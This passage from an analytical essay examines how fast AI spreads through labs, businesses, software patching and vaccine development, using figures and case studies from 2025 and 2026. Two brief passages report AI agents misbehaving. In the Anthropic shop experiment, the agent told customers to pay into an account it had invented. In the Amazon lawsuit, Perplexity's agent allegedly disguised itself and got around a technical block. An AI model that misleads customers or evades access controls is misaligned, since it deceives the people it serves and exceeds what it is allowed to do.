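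Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic in an interview published in late November. He described recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). AI could be a major factor without having sped up the whole process, if other parts of the work got harder or slower. The October finding is stronger evidence because it came from a formal assessment, but it is also older, which matters in a field where Anthropic's figure rose from 1 to 26 percent in five months.

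AI labs faced unusually few delays in adopting AI-written code. They don't need a regulator's approval to change their internal code, and they don't have to rebuild a factory. Much of what a newcomer needs to know is already in the code, and a company can usually undo a bad change. The toolkit in Google's experiment came with nearly 17,000 automated tests, so the model could check its own work in a way that few offices allow. Competition also gives the labs a strong motive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as claiming that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve recursive self-improvement. Krueger's argument relies on this kind of competitive pressure.

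People at the labs still choose much of the work and check the results. Outside the labs, programmers who use Claude divide the work with it similarly. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, found that people usually made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject.

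### What a forward-deployed engineer does

A forward-deployed engineer works for a technology supplier but spends much of the time inside a customer's organisation. The data company Palantir made the job well known long before chatbots existed. Suppose an insurer wants AI to help with claims for water damage. The engineer's work might go like this:

1. The engineer and a manager pick one slow process and agree on what would count as an improvement, such as settling a simple claim in two days instead of nine.
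2. The engineer sits with the staff who handle claims and watches. They turn out to phone the plumber whenever an invoice is for a suspiciously round sum. No manual mentions this.
3. The insurer's lawyers and security staff decide which records the model may read, and its IT department creates the accounts. This can take longer than the programming.
4. The engineer connects the model to the claims database and tests it on several hundred old claims whose outcomes are known, changing the instructions and tools until the results are good enough.
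5. For some weeks the AI drafts decisions and the staff approve or correct them. The corrections show where it still fails.
6. The insurer decides which claims the AI may settle alone, up to what amount, and who is responsible when it gets one wrong. The engineer trains the staff, then tells colleagues at the AI company what went badly so that they can improve the product.

In 2026 several of the largest technology companies set up businesses or programmes to supply this integration work. OpenAI has its Deployment Company, Anthropic has a joint venture called Ode, Microsoft has its Frontier Company, and Amazon has a $1 billion programme. All four hire forward-deployed engineers. Krueger expected AI companies to send their customers AI consultants, but the consultants they are sending are human.

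### Why the engineers are still needed

Perhaps AI cannot yet do its own integration work. Patel would expect this, since he thinks current models cannot learn on the job. A system that learned the way a new employee does could watch the claims staff or ask them about the invoices, and nobody would have to write out the office's habits as instructions.

Another possibility is that AI can already do much of this work but customers need people for trust, access and authority. A cleverer model would do little to ease the third and sixth steps at the insurer. An agent can request access to the claims database but cannot approve its own request. The insurer also needs someone to answer for a wrongly refused claim, and its directors may prefer to hear about the risks from a person whose employer has signed a contract.

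The labs are a useful place to compare these explanations because trust and access are much smaller problems there. Anthropic owns both the model and the systems it works on, and can give accounts to as many agents as it likes. If permission were the only obstacle, the labs should need few people to direct the work. Google DeepMind's 88 percent suggests that the models also lacked some ability in October 2026, at least in judging which changes were worth making. But part of that figure may reflect caution, since a lab might keep a human involved in changes that the model could have handled alone.

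Both explanations probably hold for an ordinary company, but their relative importance is changing. AI's abilities have been improving quickly, while the insurer's lawyers have much the same duties as before.

The number of engineers could grow even if AI were doing more of the work. If AI halved the engineering hours that each customer needed and the number of customers tripled, the AI companies would need 50 percent more engineers. The change in how long each step takes from one generation of models to the next would be more informative than the number of engineers. If missing ability is the main problem, the time spent on watching and testing should shrink fast as models improve. The time spent on access and responsibility might hardly change.

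Suppliers may have commercial reasons too. An engineer who has spent six months connecting one company's model to an insurer's systems has made it harder for the insurer to switch to a competitor's.

### Agents that try to do the whole job

Some experiments give an agent everything a worker would need, which removes the problem of access. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published in October 2025, tests agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay. The projects include architectural drawings, animated videos, games and data analysis, and half of them took the freelancer more than about 11 hours.

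Each agent receives the client's brief and the files that came with it. Human evaluators then compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The index leaves out jobs that require working in a team or talking to the client, so a low score points to a lack of ability rather than to a colleague who withheld a password or a manager who distrusted the agent.

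At the launch, the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5 percent of the projects, or about six of the 240. Many of the failures were basic, such as damaged files, missing parts of the job, or drawings of a house that looked different from one view to the next. Agents did better at editing sound, making images and writing reports. These 2025 scores are a poor guide to late 2026, because AI companies have since released several generations of much more capable models. But they show that when Patel made his argument in December 2025, agents could not do most freelance projects even with the integration work done for them.

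Running a shop is a different kind of test, because the work is continuous and customers respond to what the agent does. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was little more than a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, named Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, looked for suppliers on the web and dealt with customers through the office messaging system. Andon Labs' staff did the physical work, such as filling the shelves.

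Claudius had all the authority a shop manager needs, but it lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and let customers talk it into discounts. When someone offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. At one point it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models ran the shop, and it largely stopped losing money. Anthropic and Andon Labs had also given the agent better tools, including a system for tracking stock and costs, and had made it follow procedures. For example, it had to check a product's cost and delivery time before quoting a price. Anthropic credited these procedures with much of the improvement, which suggests that agents may need some of the same bureaucracy as office workers. The agent remained naive, however. It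 was ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a fixed price in the future until an employee pointed out that a 1958 law bans trading in onion futures in the United States.

Both the model and its surroundings changed, so it is impossible to say exactly how much each contributed. But someone had to notice that Claudius was quoting prices too hastily and write a rule to stop it, much as the forward-deployed engineer does at the insurer.

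### How many businesses use AI

Official surveys show AI spreading much more slowly than the labs' figures do. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that 20 percent of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 percent in 2024. The share was 55 percent among large companies and 17 percent among small ones. Large companies have more tasks to try AI on and more staff to install it.

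The US Census Bureau asks businesses about AI every two weeks. At the end of 2025, around 18 percent said they had recently used it, up from about 10 percent a few months earlier, but much of that increase came from a change in the question. The bureau used to ask about AI in producing goods or services, and now asks about AI in any part of the business, including accounting and marketing.

We can learn little about diffusion from these surveys, which measure adoption. A builder who asks a chatbot to polish one letter counts as much as a bank that has redesigned its lending around AI. Spending is a better indication of how heavily businesses use AI. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that companies on Anthropic's enterprise plan spend an average of less than $75 a month on each user who does not write code. In a rich country, that buys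 an hour or two of a professional's time. Yet 11,900 customers spend more than $100,000. Anthropic depends so heavily on its biggest customers that LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) lists their volatility among the risks to the company.

### Would human-like AI already earn trillions?

Patel in effect uses revenue to test AI's ability. Knowledge workers together earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so he argues that if AI could do what these workers do, companies would be spending trillions on it.

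AI companies' revenues have grown rapidly since he made the argument in December 2025. Anthropic took in $4.6 billion in all of 2025 and $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the company-research site Sacra. By October, Anthropic's run rate, or what it would earn in a year at its current level of sales, had reached $80 billion.

That is only 8 percent of one trillion. The run rate had grown by about 23 percent in three months, from $65 billion in July, and at that pace it would reach a trillion in another three years. Growth was much faster earlier in the year, when quarterly revenue rose by 144 percent between the first and second quarters, and anyone forecasting from that growth would have expected a trillion much sooner. Mowshowitz attributes part of the slowdown to competition, since customers disliked several of Anthropic's models and OpenAI had released an impressive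 one. A single company's revenue therefore depends on its market share as well as on what AI can do.

By Patel's test, then, AI in late 2026 does not yet match human knowledge workers. One weakness of the test is that it relies on revenue, and competition can push what customers pay far below the value of the work. Rijo reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by 40 percent compared with Opus 5. If customers had kept buying the same number of tasks, Anthropic would have earned 40 percent less for equally useful work.

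But low prices alone cannot explain the gap. A cautious estimate of the wages is $20 trillion. If AI did all of that work for a tenth of the price, its sellers would still earn $2 trillion. For Anthropic's $80 billion to pay for all of the work, AI would have to cost 0.4 percent as much as people. Including the other AI companies would raise the total, but probably not by enough to change the conclusion.

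A shortage of computers is a more serious objection. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more. Even if the company had a perfect substitute for a human worker today, it could not run enough copies to replace most of the world's office staff until someone built more data centres, so revenue would lag behind the AI's ability. Patel's test is most useful for ruling out the idea that fully human-like AI is already available in unlimited quantities and businesses are ignoring it.

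### An agent that can use a website but may not

A dispute over online shopping is an unusually clear example of the difference between what an AI agent can do and what it is allowed to do. The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, which includes an agent. A customer can ask the agent to buy cat food, and it will sign in to the customer's Amazon account, compare the products and place the order. No engineer has to connect Comet to Amazon's systems, because the agent uses the same pages as a human shopper.

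Amazon sued Perplexity in federal court in California in November 2025 under laws against unauthorised access to computers. It alleged that Perplexity had disguised Comet's agent as an ordinary Chrome browser, ignored requests to stop, and changed its software to get around a technical block. Perplexity answered that the agent acts for the customer, with the customer's password and consent, and so should have the same right to shop. It accused Amazon of wanting to protect its advertising, which an agent does not look at.

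In March 2026 the judge, Maxine Chesney, ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of customers' Amazon accounts while the case went on. She reasoned that a customer's permission was not the same as Amazon's. Perplexity appealed, and the appeals court put her order on hold that month. Neither decision settled whether the agent broke the law.

This was an attempt at bypass, since Perplexity acted without Amazon's consent. The outcome matters for self-integration well beyond shopping. If a customer's consent is enough, an agent can start work on any website where its user has an account. If the website must also agree, AI companies will have to negotiate with thousands of businesses, some of which have competing agents, as Amazon does with its shopping assistant, Rufus. A more capable agent might be harder for Amazon to detect, but that wouldn't change whether it needs Amazon's permission.

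## Software security: AI finds flaws and organisations must patch them

An AI agent may need Amazon's permission to shop there, but it doesn't need permission to look for security flaws in open-source software, which developers publish for anyone to read, use and change. Much of the internet runs on this software. Fixing the flaws involves many more people, including those who maintain the software and everyone who has installed it.

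This made 2026 something close to a natural experiment. Within a few months, AI became much better at attacking software, while the companies, volunteers and hospitals that had to respond worked much as before. If lack of capability were the main cause of delay, repairs should have sped up about as much as discoveries did.

### From a flaw to a repaired system

A software repair, or patch, usually goes through these steps:

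1. Whoever finds the flaw reports it privately to the maintainers, who look after the code. By convention, the finder keeps the details secret for 90 days or, if a patch appears sooner, for about 45 days after the patch.
2. Someone confirms that the flaw is real and judges how serious it is.
3. A programmer writes the patch.
4. The maintainers test whether it closes the flaw without breaking anything else.
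5. They release it in a new version, and often have to add it to older versions that are still in use.
6. Every organisation that uses the software installs the update, usually after trying it on a few machines.
7. Owners replace or disconnect equipment that cannot take the update.

Suppose the flaw is in a small open-source component that a hospital's infusion pumps use to send encrypted data. The component's maintainers need 14 days to produce a patch. The pump's manufacturer spends another 60 days building it into the pump's software and checking that the pump still delivers the right doses. The hospital then takes 90 days to update its pumps, because it can spare only a few at a time. The whole repair takes 164 days. An AI that produced the first patch in one day would cut the total to 151 days, a reduction of 8 percent.

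### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave organisations that build or run important software early access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The aim was to let them find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. The programme began with about 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, and later added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

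Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that, by its 22 May update, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Several said they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, so an organisation with its own programmers and release schedule could sometimes keep up with the patching.

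Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. By the same date it had reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75. A patch took two weeks on average, though this presumably excludes flaws not yet patched. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report more slowly because they needed time to design patches. Anthropic said the number patched was also low because the 90 days were not over and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it.

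The November figures are a fairer test because the 90 days had passed for the early reports. Anthropic (2026) publishes them on a dashboard that covers flaws of every severity. The security site Openwall (2026) copied the dashboard's figures from May.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by AI | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
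| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws with a patch | 6 percent | 12 percent |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without a known patch tripled, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. For each patch that maintainers released between the two dates, Anthropic sent them nearly seven new reports and its models found 28 more possible flaws. Maintainers have released the 629 patches, but many users may not have installed them.

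Some critics think the flaws matter less than Anthropic suggests. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from a company that tracks vulnerabilities, counts 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, about 0.5 percent of the year's total. Attackers had exploited only two of them. Most may have been of little use to attackers, or defenders may have fixed them in time. VulnCheck also counts 217 fixes, but includes only the entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of the dispute, finds that part of the criticism holds and part rests on a misreading. It adds that outsiders cannot see which flaws partners such as Microsoft find and quietly patch in their own software. The published figures therefore cover the open-source projects much better than the partners' software.

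### More skill or more money?

The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, disputes that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence and separated finding a flaw from exploiting it, which means turning it into a working attack. It combined about fifteen tests, most of them of exploitation, and put Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The jump is clear, though its size is uncertain, with a 90 percent range of 3 to 13 months.

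The gain in finding flaws is harder to establish. In May, the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 262 percent above its 2025 level. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, after its maintainers had already checked the code with several AI tools.

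This makes the effect of greater ability harder to isolate in 2026, because spending rose too. The distinction matters little to a volunteer with forty new reports to read, but it matters more to anyone deciding how quickly to install a patch, because an AI that is better at exploiting known flaws makes each week of delay more dangerous. The same skill helps defenders, since a working demonstration shows that a reported flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks fewer false alarms may be one of the model's main practical benefits.

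### Which steps still wait for people

Much of the open-source backlog comes from confirming that the flaws are real. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to do this, and calls this human review the rate-limiting step. Of the 37,966 possible flaws, the firms had examined 6,376 by November and judged 94 percent of these to be real. Up to 4,100 of the confirmed flaws had not yet reached a maintainer, though some were already known. The delay also wastes work. In September, VulnCheck found 18 cases in which maintainers had fixed a flaw before Anthropic told them about it. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot project in which GitHub and Microsoft also had to filter heavily, turning thousands of raw AI findings into 99 checked reports for six projects.

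In October Anthropic launched a service that skips the security firms' review and sends findings straight to projects that ask for them, leaving maintainers to do the checking. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service only for projects that can already keep up with reports, and acknowledges that many cannot. VulnCheck reports that curl's maintainers rejected 19 of the first 34 published findings, rated six as minor and had yet to assess the other nine. Curl is an unusually hard case because so many people and tools have already searched its code. But a security firm may also call a flaw real when the maintainers see no reason to fix it, so the 94 percent figure for real findings overstates how many reports are useful to maintainers.

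AI already does much of the work of writing patches. Anthropic sells companies a tool called Claude Security, which scans their code and proposes fixes. In its first three weeks, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says this went faster than the open-source work largely because the companies were fixing their own code, while open-source patches usually depend on volunteers. The companies patched many more flaws despite using the weaker model, though the two sets of flaws may have differed in difficulty. SecurityWeek reports that a person must still approve each patch before the company deploys it.

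The volunteers' time is limited. The OpenJS Foundation supports many projects written in JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages. Its security team stopped work from 17 September to 6 October to rest, following curl's example. In *Newsletter #017*, team member Gascón (2026) writes that unpaid volunteers do most of the checking and patching for JavaScript software. The team published 34 flaws that September, its highest monthly total so far, although it was closed for almost half the month. In August, Anthropic had offered $35 million in Claude credits to support open-source security, including patching. Credits can pay for AI to draft and test more patches, but they don't directly pay volunteers to review them.

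Developers can also write a patch but not release it to users. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses research on fixes that developers had added to a project's main code but not to the released versions people were using.

An AI company could go around slow maintainers by publishing its own corrected copy of a program, which open-source licences generally let anyone do without asking permission. But users would have to hear about the copy, decide to trust it and switch to it. The infusion pump would keep running the old version until its manufacturer switched.

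### Hospitals, utilities and old equipment

Some of the flaws on Anthropic's dashboard are in software that safety-critical sectors use. They include one in DHIS2, which health ministries use to collect data, and one in open62541, which lets industrial machines exchange data. Another was in wolfSSL, an encryption component in billions of devices. wolfSSL's maintainers patched the flaw, but many of those devices get new software only when a manufacturer supplies it.

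A website can usually restart within minutes to apply a patch, but a water treatment plant may have to wait for planned maintenance before it can safely restart its control system. If a manufacturer or regulator has certified a machine with one version of its software, a new version may have to go through some of the tests again. AI can prepare the update and run many of the tests on a simulated plant, but the operator still has to choose a time when the real plant can stop.

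Old equipment is a worse problem. A hospital scanner can keep working for years after its maker stops supporting the software, which leaves the hospital with no official patch to install. The hospital can disconnect the scanner from the network, which may make it less useful, or replace it. An AI might write an unofficial patch, but the hospital would have to take responsibility for running it on a machine that examines patients.

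In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that attackers can cause harm without waiting for an organisation to adopt anything. Their forecast of slow economic change therefore doesn't imply that the dangers will arrive slowly. They expect hospitals, power grids, schools and small government agencies to be at real risk because their defences are weak, and they call Glasswing important but insufficient. They want governments to invest in resilience, for example by paying for AI-assisted security testing at these institutions.

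### What happened when the threat was urgent

The backlog suggests that institutions will hold AI back, but an emergency in October 2026 suggests the opposite. On the evening of 20 October, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind most websites, warned of two critical flaws that researchers had found with AI's help. They released the patches the next day. Nearly 70 percent of websites needed the update, according to *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (Krebs, 2026), and attackers were already exploiting the flaws.

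Many institutions reacted within hours. Dozens of government agencies issued warnings overnight, and ABC News' *Rush is on to patch AI-discovered software vulnerability* (2026) describes governments and companies working through the night to update their software. Some took their websites offline. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many sites, began filtering out attacks at about four in the morning London time. This gave some protection to customers who had not yet installed the patch.

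If an organisation can install an urgent update overnight, it does not need the months it may take to install an ordinary one. Part of the usual delay comes from having other things to do, and a strong enough motive can remove that part, as Krueger would expect. Some Glasswing partners also sped up without a single dramatic emergency. The security company Palo Alto Networks put more than five times as many patches as usual into one release, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

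The PHP emergency was a favourable case, however, because everyone knew which flaws to fix, a patch was ready, and web servers are easier to update than control systems. Even so, some site owners had to do more than install a patch. Greig (2026), in *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities*, quotes the PHP team's reminder that it no longer updates version 8.1 or earlier. A site that still relied on one of these versions might have to be partly rewritten for a newer one. An organisation also cannot work through the night for each of several thousand flaws.

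### The outages of November 2026

Several large computer systems failed within a week in November, and people wondered whether AI was responsible. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists the main failures. Microsoft's email and office services went down on 11 November. On 13 November, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide halt in 25 years. A software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase on 16 November. On 17 November, Apple and the hotel company Marriott had problems, and the National Security Agency (NSA) lost an internal network it uses for classified messages.

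The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft traced its failure to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, and said AI was not the cause. In a separate incident, attackers breached an unclassified CIA system.

Only one of the outages was attributed to hurried patching. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including the NSA's, had not restarted properly after the patching that followed the PHP alert. The NSA said only that its network had failed during scheduled routine maintenance. Both accounts could be true, since organisations often install patches during routine maintenance. If Clayton is right, the episode shows why organisations test updates before installing them, even when waiting leaves them open to attack. On the day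 the NSA's network failed, US cyber authorities urged organisations to immediately patch another flaw, in the programming language Java, which a security company had found with AI's help.

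## Vaccines: a design in two days and eleven months of testing

Unlike a software patch, which programmers can test on a copy of the software, a vaccine has to be tested on people. The Covid-19 pandemic showed how long that takes even when governments are in a hurry. The American company Moderna finished designing its vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, according to the fact-checking site Gigafact. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the vaccine on 18 December. Design took less than one percent of the 342 days between the sequence's publication and the authorisation.

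### From sequence to authorisation

Moderna's vaccine contains messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. Cells follow the instructions to make the spike protein found on the virus's surface, and the immune system learns to attack it. Most of the dates below come from *Testimony of Dr. Stephen Hoge* (Hoge, 2021), which Moderna's president gave to Congress.

| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days | What took the time |
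|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 11 to 13 January | 2 | Working out an mRNA sequence for the spike protein |
| First batch | 13 January to 16 March | 63 | Making the batch, testing it and setting up a trial |
| Small trials | 16 March to 27 July | 133 | Two doses, antibody tests and safety checks |
| Large trial | 27 July to 30 November | 126 | Recruitment, two doses, infections and safety follow-up |
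| FDA review | 30 November to 18 December | 18 | Checking the data and consulting outside advisers |

Moderna designed its vaccine quickly because it had done much of the work before the virus appeared. It had been developing vaccines against related coronaviruses since 2015 and already knew that the spike protein was a good target. It had also spent years working out how to wrap mRNA in tiny particles of fat so that the mRNA would enter cells intact. The company had raised more than $5 billion over ten years.

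The first batch took 25 days to make. Moderna then spent 17 days testing it before shipping it to the National Institutes of Health, which gave the first volunteer a dose three weeks later.

The small trials tested for common side effects and for antibodies, the proteins that block a virus. Volunteers had to wait 28 days between doses, so none could have had a second dose before mid-April. Slides by Moderna (2020) list what the company needed before it could start the large trial: antibody and safety results from people who had received both doses, a safety report from a second trial of 600 people, and evidence from animals that the vaccine protected them and did not make the disease worse.

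### Waiting for infections

On 27 July, NIAID's *Phase 3 Clinical Trial of Investigational Vaccine for COVID-19 Begins* (2020) announced the large trial, which had about 30,000 volunteers. Half received the vaccine and half a placebo, an injection with no active ingredient. Researchers could judge the vaccine only by comparing the number of Covid-19 cases in the two groups, so they had to wait for some volunteers to catch the disease in their ordinary lives.

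Moderna planned to collect 151 cases, as Oloo (2020) explains in *A Comparison of Vaccine Efficacy Elements in Advanced Stage Clinical Trial Protocols*. That number would give the trial a 90 percent chance of success if the vaccine prevented 60 percent of cases. The company assumed that 0.75 percent of unvaccinated volunteers would fall ill every six months. The expected wait is

*t = C / (½N × r × (2 − e))*

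where *C* is the number of cases needed, *N* the number of volunteers, *r* the share of unvaccinated people who fall ill each month, and *e* the share of cases the vaccine prevents. With Moderna's assumptions, the placebo group would have about 113 cases in six months and the vaccinated group 45, so 151 cases would take about 5.75 months. With 3,000 volunteers it would take nearly five years. Researchers also ignored any case that began less than 14 days after the second dose, which added six weeks for each volunteer.

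In fact the cases came much faster, because the epidemic was growing. By 7 November there were 95, with 90 in the placebo group and five in the vaccinated group. The FDA's *Moderna COVID-19 Vaccine* (2020), a briefing for its outside advisers, calculates from this that the vaccine prevented 94.5 percent of cases. Two weeks later the placebo group had 185 cases and the vaccinated group had 11.

A trial of a vaccine this effective doesn't need 151 cases to show that it works. Moderna had planned to take a first look at the data after 53 cases. If a vaccine prevents 94 percent of cases, typically 50 of those 53 would be in the placebo group and three in the vaccine group. Even at the infection rate the company had assumed, 53 cases would take under three months to accumulate.

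But the FDA also wanted about two months of safety data after the second dose for the typical volunteer, because most side effects appear within six weeks of vaccination. The trial didn't reach that point until the second half of November. An earlier surge of infections would have saved little time unless the FDA had also accepted a shorter follow-up.

### Operation Warp Speed

Developing a vaccine can take ten years or longer, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2020) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Operation Warp Speed was a partnership between the US health and defence departments, launched in May 2020 to develop Covid-19 vaccines much faster. It supported six candidates, and by the end of the year the departments had committed about $13 billion to vaccines.

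GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes how the companies saved time. They began with a small number of volunteers, as usual, but ran later stages side by side. One company said it would normally spend six months reviewing its second-stage results before starting a large trial, but this time it took three weeks. All five companies that had begun large trials by January 2021 did so before their first small ones had finished. Some companies also ran animal studies at the same time as human trials, or relied on safety data from older vaccines made in the same way.

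Factories started making the vaccines before anyone knew whether they were effective. Companies would normally be reluctant to make millions of doses that they might have to throw away, so in some cases the government took on the financial risk. This allowed Moderna to deliver 17.8 million doses in the 13 days between authorisation and the end of the year.

The FDA saved time by reading the evidence in instalments, a practice called rolling review. Moderna applied on 30 November with data from early that month and sent data from a longer follow-up a week later. The FDA had not checked the second set as thoroughly when it briefed its advisers, but its results agreed with those of the first.

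Companies, then, spend much of the usual ten years waiting for money, a meeting or their own decisions. In 2020 the government and the companies removed a lot of this waiting without more capable AI. Krueger could cite that as proof that institutions can go much faster. It is weaker support for his claim that a shortage of skilled people keeps them slow, because they sped up mainly when the government became willing to spend more money and accept more risk.

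Even so, production fell behind. By the end of January 2021 the companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of what they were due to deliver by the end of March. One factory waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that had once arrived within a week. Officials gave vaccine makers priority on 18 supply contracts and sped up visas for foreign technicians. Filling vials was one of Moderna's bottlenecks, so the company asked to put up to 15 doses in each vial instead of 10.

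### Could AI shorten the testing?

An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved Moderna two days. AI could have saved more time by speeding up the work around the trials. *Accelerating outbreak clinical trials*, from the health organisation PATH, describes how PATH and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, assessed AI for drafting trial plans. AI could also help by forecasting where infections will occur. If it can pick trial sites where twice as many people are about to fall ill, the wait for enough infections to test the vaccine halves.

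Saving more time would require regulators to accept different evidence. CEPI's 100 Days Mission aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognising a new threat. For Covid-19, the hundredth day after the sequence was published was 20 April 2020, when Moderna's earliest volunteers were just getting their second dose. Meeting the target would have meant either having much of the evidence beforehand or authorising the vaccine without a large trial.

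Researchers could gather that evidence by designing and testing a vaccine for one member of each dangerous family of viruses. When a related virus appeared, they would only need to swap in its sequence. Regulators already allow something like this for flu vaccines, whose makers regularly update the strains without running a new trial of this size.

An outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a rare kind of Ebola, tested these preparations in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2026. CEPI signed its first vaccine contracts within two weeks, and the first volunteers received a dose 80 days after the first reported case (Lurie and Kelland, *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough*, 2026). By late August CEPI was backing five candidates, one of them built on technology similar to that of a licensed smallpox vaccine (CEPI, *African Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine candidate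 to be advanced to clinical trials*, 2026). But by 13 September there were more than 7,200 confirmed cases and over 3,500 deaths, and still no licensed vaccine (CEPI, *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling*, 2026). Gavi's *From market failure to epidemic preparedness* presents the lack of a vaccine as a market failure. Companies have little reason to develop one for a virus that rarely infects anyone, however cheap the design becomes.

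Another proposal is the human challenge trial, in which researchers give volunteers a vaccine or a placebo and then deliberately infect them. Suppose 100 young adults take part, half on a placebo, and 60 percent of the placebo group fall ill. If the vaccine worked as well as Moderna's, there would be about 30 cases in the placebo group and two in the vaccinated group within weeks. But researchers would first have to find a dose of virus that infects people without making them dangerously ill, and the result would be weak evidence of how well the vaccine protects 80-year-olds. Such a trial would be indefensible for a virus like Bundibugyo, which has caused almost half as many deaths as confirmed infections.

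A challenge trial also can't replace the safety data from thousands of people, so some researchers hope that computer models will predict side effects. Rare ones are especially hard to predict and to test for. GAO cites early figures of 2.5 severe allergic reactions per million doses of Moderna's vaccine and 11.1 per million for Pfizer's. Moderna's large trial gave volunteers roughly 30,000 doses, so at that rate it had about a 7 percent chance of producing even one such reaction. To have a 95 percent chance, it would have needed about 1.2 million doses.

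Making the trial a few months longer would not have solved this problem. Doctors discovered how common the reactions were by monitoring people after authorisation. More than 70 percent of the reactions occurred within 15 minutes of vaccination, so clinics could catch most of them by asking people to wait. An AI might warn doctors what to look for, but they would still need data from a very large number of people to know whether the warning was right.

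### Amodei's argument

Anthropic's chief executive accepts that experiments take time and still expects enormous progress. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, predicts that powerful AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of biology and medicine into five to ten. By powerful AI he means something like a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He argues as follows:

1. More than half of progress in biology arguably comes from a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, which often give scientists a new way to measure or alter living things.
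2. These discoveries depend heavily on talent. The same few people often make several of them, and many could have come sooner. Scientists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.
3. AI that did everything a biologist does, including directing laboratory work, could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, with many projects running at once.
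4. Clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit. Better drugs would get through faster.
5. If each drug took about a year from start to finish and scientists needed only a few attempts, ten years would be long enough for a transformation.

He doubts that AI could produce a century of progress in a single year, because some experiments have to follow others.

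Moderna's history supports the second and third steps. The company's two-day design relied on years of earlier research, which more or better scientists might have finished sooner. The trial arithmetic supports the fourth step, since a trial of a vaccine that prevents nearly all cases needs only a third as many infections to show that it works.

Amodei goes further and says that regulators arguably should have approved the mRNA vaccines in about two months instead of nine. Nine months is roughly the time from Moderna's first volunteer to its authorisation. Two months would have meant approval in mid-May, just before Moderna announced antibody results from eight people. The case for taking that risk is that people also die during a delay, and the US death toll rose by about 150,000 in the eight weeks after 11 December 2020. But approval in May would have made few doses available, because Moderna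 signed its main manufacturing partner only that month and the company that filled its vials only in June.

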